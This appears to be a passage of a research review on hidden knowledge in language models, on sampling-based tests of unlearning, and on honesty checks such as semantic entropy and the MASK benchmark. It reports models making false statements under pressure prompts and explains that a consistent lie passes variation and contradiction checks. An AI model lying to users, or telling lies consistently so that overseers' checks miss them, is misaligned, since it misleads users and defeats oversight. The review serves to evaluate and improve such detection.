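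$K$ can also be low for a model that usually answers correctly. In the Canberra example, each phrasing of "Canberra" is less probable than "Sydney" or "Melbourne", so $K$ is 0 even though the model answers "Canberra" 64% of the time. None of the three external scores adds up the probabilities of different wordings, so some of the gap between internal and external scores may come from wording rather than hidden knowledge. But wording can't explain the cases in which no correct answer appeared in any form.

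### 1,000 samples per question

The study used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. These questions each have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples at a temperature of 1, and another language model graded them. The reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it by hand in those cases.

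The classifier gave a higher $K$ than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). This relative gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well for Llama. Prompting a model to check an answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge that it fails to express when it generates one.

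For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. Excluding questions where a sample gave the correct answer in other words lowers this to 7.2%, which is about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. For the other seven-eighths, the classifier didn't rank the correct answer first, so most of the answers the model never generated show no sign of being perfectly known.

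If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, we can be 95% confident that the model generates one less than about 0.3% of the time, but not that it never does.

### Does the classifier read knowledge or add it?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it could have learned the facts from them. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions hardly changed the results. The classifier is therefore unlikely to have supplied the answers itself.

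The classifier could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like. The researchers trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2. They did this because a classifier trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn to detect *whether* the model knows an answer, instead of which answer is right. A preference for probable answers is unlikely to explain the result, because a classifier that simply favoured them would rank an answer that the model never generates near the bottom.

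But samples at a temperature of 2 are often odd or badly formed, while the reference answers come from a database and are presumably well formed. A classifier that had learned to give well-formed names higher scores would favour the reference answer for the wrong reason. Partial matches between the reference answer and the question, such as "Volvo" or a shared surname, might also raise its score.

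The researchers added only correct answers that the model never generated. The most useful missing control would be to add wrong ones as well, such as reference answers to other questions of the same type. If the classifier also ranked these wrong answers first in several per cent of cases, the 9% would be much less impressive.

### Later evidence on classifiers

Later studies have tested parts of this argument without repeating the 1,000-sample experiment. The most direct criticism comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time, although half were invalid. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's raw scores for "YES"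 and "NO" already achieved 0.887. The model favoured "YES" so strongly that this difference never changed its answer. Correcting this bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's advantage over the raw scores shrank to 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a good reason to try token probabilities before hidden states, but a constant bias towards answering "correct" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Such a bias raises P(True) for every candidate without changing their order, and $K$ depends only on the order. The tasks were also very different, since logical conclusions don't require the model to recall an obscure fact.

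Their results do strengthen the worry about superficial cues. When the 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the model's hidden states did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818). But many of the wrong conclusions were unfinished fragments, which are easier to spot than a wrong name.

A classifier can also do well by recognising easy questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from hidden states for the question alone, using either that model's own or another model's. The two generally worked about equally well, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had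 none on mathematics. Knowing how hard a question is can't help a classifier rank answers to that question, so this criticism applies less to *Inside-Out* than to studies that label single answers right or wrong.

Results from other tasks are mixed:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt.
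- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared hidden states with the best combination of output-based signals. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on a task where the output signals were already nearly perfect.
- In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), classifiers on hidden states chose the right option more often than the models did.
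- *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer, in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Hidden states therefore seem to hold some information that outputs leave out, but the amount depends heavily on the task and on how well the researchers used the outputs. Even if a classifier can extract this information, the model may not use it, which matters if a belief is partly defined by its effects on behaviour.

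### Can a different prompt bring the answer out?

An answer that never appears under one prompt may be common under another. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. For every model and dataset, more questions had at least one correct answer with reasoning on. The share of such questions nearly doubled in some cases, although most questions asked for a single fact and needed no logical steps.

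Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, it scored 26.2% on one set of difficult questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts before answering explained much of the rest. Models may not do this well by default, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach them to.

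In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in larger models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of their four questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning. In models built to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't otherwise know. These failures are much milder than 1,000 wrong answers in a row, since a fact fails the test if the model usually gets even one of the four questions wrong.

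Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. Allowing a model to decline can also keep it from generating a correct answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to say "unsure" when they lacked confidence, then blocked the tokens for that reply. Blocking them raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on questions about well-known subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%. The paper's main measure is less convincing because it counts a fact as stored if any of the most probable tokens shares three consecutive characters with the answer.

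### What this means for candidate sets

No method of building a candidate set from a model's outputs reliably includes an answer that the model almost never generates. Random samples and beams will usually miss it, and minimum Bayes risk decoding adds no new replies. Diversity-steered sampling might find it, but correct importance weights would reduce its estimated probability to almost zero. Drawing more samples helps very little. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the covered mass.

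A candidate set that omits an answer the model almost never generates can still be faithful, because it correctly shows that the model hardly ever gives that answer. But the omission doesn't show that nothing in the model favours the answer. To test whether anything does, researchers have to supply the answer themselves and then either ask the model to judge it or examine the model's hidden states, so they need to know the plausible answers in advance. Turning on reasoning removes this requirement, but the samples then come from a different output distribution.

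### When sampling finds what a greedy reply hides

Information can also be missing from a model's greedy reply but appear often in samples. This is a problem for many tests of *unlearning* (training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or dangerous knowledge), because they check only the greedy reply. In the Canberra example, greedy decoding returns "Sydney", so such a test would count Canberra as forgotten even though the model names it in 64% of samples.

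Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much repeated sampling reveals. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully sample $j$ reveals the information, their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right].$$

They drew 200 samples per question and averaged over all possible groups of $k$. When each sample either reveals the answer or doesn't, and $c$ of the 200 do, the estimate is

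$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{200}{k}.$$

For $k = 128$, one revealing sample out of 200 gives an estimate of 64%, and two give 87%.

One of their three tests was TOFU, which consists of questions about invented authors. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had learned about 200 of these authors and applied several methods for making it forget 20 of them. They also trained a model that never saw those 20. The table shows how often the replies gave the correct answer, with samples drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation:

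| Model | Greedy reply | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Never saw the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods that try to make unwanted answers less probable while preserving the rest of the model's knowledge.

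For NPO, greedy replies have almost the same average accuracy as single samples, but they are misleading about individual questions. The greedy reply was wrong for 81% of questions, yet 10.7% of samples on those questions were correct. A user who can ask repeatedly therefore has a good chance of getting an answer that was counted as forgotten based on the greedy reply.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the last row of the table weakens that conclusion. A model that never saw the information got 62.2% of the answers right at least once in 128 samples, presumably because many questions, such as those about an author's genre, are easy to guess. NPO's 74.5% is above this baseline, so some information probably remained. But BLUR-NPO scored below it, at 55.2%, so its correct samples aren't evidence that the information survived.

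The results on real news articles have the same weakness. NPO's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128. But when asked which number would replace bus route 666, even the model trained without the articles produced the correct "669" in one of 64 samples.

Sampling settings can also hide leaks. On TOFU, with a top-p threshold of 0.2, the scores stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1, because truncation had removed the less probable tokens that began the leaked answers.

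The researchers also propose RULE, a method that repeatedly samples from the model, collects the replies that leak and trains against them. On TOFU, it reduced the leak rate at 128 samples to 4.1%, far below the 62.2% that a model never trained on the information reached by guessing. RULE may therefore have taught the model to avoid the correct answers instead of removing what it had learned about them. The researchers tested only outputs, so their results can't distinguish the two.

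## When do honesty checks based on uncertainty mislead?

Most honesty checks, like tests of unlearning, rely on a model's outputs, and a false answer may come from a mistake, overconfidence or dishonesty.

Researchers use three main kinds of check. *Variation checks* repeat a question several times and flag answers that change between samples. *Confidence checks* compare a model's stated confidence with how often its samples agree. *Contradiction checks* compare a model's statement in one situation with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. All three depend on a candidate set, so a poor set can change the result, but some failures remain even with a perfect set.

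### Error, overconfidence and dishonesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accepts it as true. A sincere statement can therefore be false, and a lie can happen to be true. *Overconfidence* is confidence that is too high, compared either with how often the model is right or with how often it gives that answer itself. The table applies these definitions to four cases, assuming for simplicity that neutral answers show what a model believes:

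| Answers to neutral questions | Statement | Error | Overconfidence | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Sydney" | "Sydney", 99% sure | Yes | Yes, compared with the facts | No |
| "Canberra" 64% of the time | "Canberra", 95% sure | No | Yes, compared with its own answers | Possibly |
| Always "Canberra" | "Sydney", to support a user's false claim | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always "Sydney" | "Canberra", to please a user | No | No | Yes |

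In the second case, a confidence check gives the same result whether the model is misreporting its confidence or is just bad at estimating it.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current uncertainty methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not whether they are correct, so they miss confident errors. This is a serious fault in an error detector but matters less in an honesty check, because a sincere but false answer should pass an honesty check.

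### How semantic entropy works

The best-known variation check is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the question is identical. The method has five steps:

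1. Draw ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Score each answer by its average log-probability per token.
3. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
4. Convert the scores back to probabilities, add them up within each group, and rescale the totals $P_i$ to sum to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy, $-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$, and flag the question if it is high.

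The discrete version, which only counts the answers in each group, worked about as well. It is also closer to the answer distribution, because averaging over tokens changes the probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this averaging has little theoretical justification.

Their samples were not quite faithful either, because they used top-k sampling with k = 50 and top-p sampling with p = 0.9. In the Canberra example, this truncation would remove the empty reply and lower the semantic entropy from 0.99 to 0.86 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

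Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped replies, 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states, and 0.698 for P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer.

They also adapted the method to longer text. They split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy identified false claims better overall than asking the model whether each claim was true.

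Some mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. When some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year, the method treated them as different and flagged a correct answer. OATML's own explanation of its research, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), describes the opposite mistake. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only one was right.

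Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not meant to detect consistent errors learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar added that the most dangerous failures come from systems that do something bad but are "confident and systematic".

Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, but newer methods often match or beat it, including some that need only one output. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on five models. On questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy had an average prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.589, while the best method, Semantic Density, scored 0.644. Semantic Density measures how closely the model's other samples cluster around the meaning of a particular answer.

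Another drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it requires, which OATML estimates at about ten times that of simply answering the question. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a successor that requires less computation, semantic entropy probes, which predict the entropy from a model's hidden states. A probe that predicts semantic entropy accurately will also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

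### Comparing a statement with an elicited belief

A lie can be perfectly consistent, so detecting one requires something to compare it with. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark for this purpose. Its 1,500 examples concern checkable facts, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each example, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic situation that rewards a false statement.
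2. Ask a neutral question about the same fact three times. If it has a yes-or-no answer, ask two related questions as well.
3. Use a language model to convert each response into a definite answer, or to record that there isn't one.
4. Count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts a consistent set of neutral answers.

Across ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the comparison by size is of more lasting interest. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A test that only checked whether neutral answers were true would have made the larger models look more honest.

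Human labels matched the automatic procedure's verdicts on 86.4% of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its original role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the procedure's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. These answers are useful support, though they come from the model under test.

The score doesn't count evasive replies or examples with no consistent belief as lies, so a model with no stable beliefs would appear perfectly honest. In some analyses, Ren and colleagues exclude the examples without a consistent belief, which stops those examples from making a model look more honest.

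They also don't test for intent, even though their definition of lying requires it. They assume it from the situation, and they avoided obviously fictional prompts to make role-play a less likely explanation.

One of the benchmark's six types of example does not require researchers to estimate the model's beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt in these examples gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Researchers can then compare what the model says with the facts in the prompt.

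### How the candidate set changes the verdict

In the Canberra example, a beam of four contains "Sydney", "Melbourne" and two of the eight phrasings of "Canberra". Weighting these replies by probability gives a very different picture of the model:

| | True answer distribution | Weighted beam of four |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 64% | 33% |
| Sydney | 20% | 42% |
| Melbourne | 12% | 25% |
| (empty reply) | 4% | 0% |
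| Semantic entropy | 0.99 nats | 1.08 nats |

A variation check would give the same result for both entropies unless its threshold fell between 0.99 and 1.08. The favoured answer has changed from Canberra to Sydney, but the check can miss this because entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability.

If a researcher compares the model's stated answer with the answer that appears most probable, "Canberra" looks insincere and "Sydney" passes. A check on stated confidence fails in the same way. "Canberra, 64% sure" appears to overstate the model's confidence by 31 percentage points, while "Sydney, 42% sure" looks exactly right, although the model answers "Sydney" only 20% of the time.

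Random samples are much less likely to reverse the favourite. In sets of ten, Sydney comes out ahead of Canberra only about 3% of the time. But ten samples are still too few for a confidence check. Suppose a model fails the check when its stated confidence in an answer differs from that answer's share of the samples by more than 20 points. A model that accurately states 64% confidence would still fail about 18% of the time. With 100 samples per question, it would almost never fail, provided the samples come from the unaltered distribution.

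Contradiction checks also depend on the decoder. If a researcher asks this model the same neutral question three times with greedy decoding, it answers "Sydney" every time, so Sydney looks like a firm belief and a later "Canberra" looks like a lie. If the researcher instead samples at temperature 1, all three answers agree only 27% of the time, so the researcher would usually record no belief. When they do agree, the answer is Canberra 96% of the time.

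### Confident errors about facts a model knows

Even an accurate candidate set can mislead when a model is confidently wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors, often called *confident hallucinations*, on questions a model could answer. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and counted a model as knowing an answer if its greedy reply and five samples at a temperature of 0.5 were all correct.

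The researchers then put one of two short introductions before the same questions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the threshold. Methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain therefore missed many of these errors.

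The story about Bob is weak evidence of a failure, because a model might answer wrongly to imitate a struggling student. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore added more ordinary prompts, including requests for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

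With realistic prompts, the base models gave wrong answers to 3.7% to 10.6% of the questions they knew. The highest rate in any setting was 13.9%. The models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors with realistic prompts, depending on the model, question set and measure. These figures suggest that the models gave confident wrong answers to roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions they knew.

The test of knowledge was fairly lenient. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and prefers the correct one by two to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives the correct answer 80% of the time, so it has a 33% chance of getting all five samples right.

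The researchers tested whether the models had the knowledge by shifting the models' hidden states in the direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5–7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the researchers' distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors remained in both groups.

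Simhi and colleagues call errors despite knowledge "dishonest" because they conflict with the model's knowledge. But an instruction to be accurate gives a model no reason to deceive, so "confident error" seems a better description. A contradiction check could easily misclassify these errors as lies, since the model answers a plain question correctly and then gives a contradictory answer after a different prompt.

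Some of the answers MASK counts as lies may therefore result from ordinary sensitivity to wording. This is unlikely to explain most of them, because MASK's lie rates are much higher than the error rates in *HACK*, although the two studies used different models and questions. A direct control would reword each pressure prompt without giving the model a reason to lie.

### The same falsehood in every sample

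*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies *self-consistent errors*, in which the greedy answer and all 15 samples express the same falsehood. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

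They then tested several error detectors on answers from four models. The table shows the average AUROC over two question sets. The *probes* are classifiers trained on hidden states, here using a different question set from the one in the test:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
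| Probe on the same model | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the same model and a second one | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition of these errors, because the researchers selected errors with no variation, while the correct answers could vary. The other detectors' weak results are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

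Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and sampling at 1 would expose some of these errors. Suppose a model gives one short answer 81% of the time and another 19% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first answer's share to 95%, and the chance that all 15 samples give that answer rises from about 5% to 46%. But if the model gives the false answer almost every time at a temperature of 1, no reasonable number of samples will reveal a problem.

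A model may repeat a falsehood because it learned a common misconception, because it encodes the right answer but almost never generates it, or because it tells the same lie in every context. Semantic entropy is zero in all three cases. A contradiction check also passes them, because the neutral answers match the statement. Passing is correct for a sincere misconception, but it means the check fails to detect a consistent lie.

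### Questions with several valid answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. If a model knows eight desert animals and names each equally often, its semantic entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, more than twice the value in the Canberra example.

A confidence check also goes wrong here. The model might say it is 99% sure that "camel" is a correct answer, yet name the camel in only one sample out of eight. The first number is the model's confidence that camels live in deserts and the second is how often it mentions them, so they don't conflict.

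*Why Don't You Know?* measures this effect with 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third is ambiguous because it leaves out information needed to identify the answer. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table shows the average PRR over five models:

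| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when questions had several correct answers, but the effect varied between models. The PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, but fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests that a smaller model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger one may have learned several and alternate between them. If so, a model can appear less certain because it has learned more of the correct answers. Performance declined similarly in a smaller test of the reasoning models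 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite mistake. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, though the prompts didn't invite them to. They usually settled on one interpretation, and their answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers. A model may answer the question it assumed honestly and even correctly, but it is overconfident about what the user meant.

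In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating a question's ambiguity from its plausible interpretations, without generating any answers, because it argues that answers are the wrong evidence. Its example is "Who won the championship in 2024?" If a model always assumes the same sport, you can't see the ambiguity in its answers. If it also doesn't know who won, its answers can vary for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

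### Do other signals help?

Probes catch some of the errors that variation checks miss. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on examples of which 65% were confident errors made despite the model having the relevant knowledge. It detected such errors 1–5% better than the other methods they tried. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. The probes also worked on new kinds of prompt, losing less than 5% of their performance. But training them requires labelled examples from each model, and they still missed many confident errors.

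The second model in the table of self-consistent errors helps because different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

However, Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the second model mainly contributes its own knowledge. When they used a 72-billion-parameter model to check a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. This makes the method good for finding errors, but it provides little evidence about honesty because the larger model's hidden states don't show what the smaller one believes.

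Varying the prompt tests honesty more directly and needs no access to hidden states. It exposes errors the model makes despite knowing the answer, because the model answers the plain question correctly. Small changes in wording may not be enough, though. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced confident errors under different realistic prompts. On questions from Google searches, the overlap between prompts was 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random groups of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore produce confident errors repeatedly, and a misconception will persist under any neutral rewording.

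Stated confidence is a useful second signal for some models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 on questions with one correct answer, compared with 0.454 for semantic entropy. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those questions wrong, so the exact figure is uncertain. The PRR of stated confidence fell to about 0.3 when there were several valid answers or when the test included ambiguous questions. A confidence check also can't use stated confidence as independent evidence, because stated confidence is what it tests.

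Clarifying the question can show where uncertainty comes from. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to label the likely source. Clarification greatly reduced uncertainty on questions labelled ambiguous but had little effect when the model lacked knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a measure of ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, though training its models requires examples labelled for ambiguity.

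### Failures and the tests that reveal them

The tests below are based on the causes of each failure, and researchers have tried only some of these tests. Consistent deception is the hardest failure to detect, because a model that tells the same lie in response to every neutral question gives no contradictory answers.

| Failure | Cause | Direction of the mistake | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
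| Incomplete beam | The beam omits many phrasings of an answer | An honest "Canberra" looks insincere and "Sydney" passes | Compare with a large set of unaltered samples |
| Too few samples | Chance variation | Accurate statements of confidence look too high or too low | Repeat with at least 100 new samples |
| Cooled or truncated samples | The settings change the distribution | Usually makes the model look too certain, but can do the reverse | Sample at temperature 1 without truncation |
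| Bad grouping | The method splits one meaning or merges two | Uncertainty looks too high after splitting and too low after merging | Have people check the groups |
| Several valid answers | The model alternates between correct answers | Honest, correct answers look uncertain or overconfident | Ask the model to judge each answer separately |
| Ambiguous question | The model settles on one interpretation | Overconfidence passes | Supply different clarifications and see whether the answer changes |
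| Confident error despite knowledge | The wording of the prompt leads to a wrong answer | The error passes a variation check but can look like a lie in a contradiction check | Vary the wording without adding a reason to lie |
| Sincere misconception | The model learned something false | The error passes, although the model is honest | Check the facts or consult a different model |
| No stable belief | Neutral answers contradict one another | The model looks more honest than the evidence shows | Calculate the lie rate only where beliefs are consistent |
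| Consistent deception | The model gives the same lie to neutral questions | Dishonesty passes | Change the incentives and examine hidden states, though neither is conclusive |
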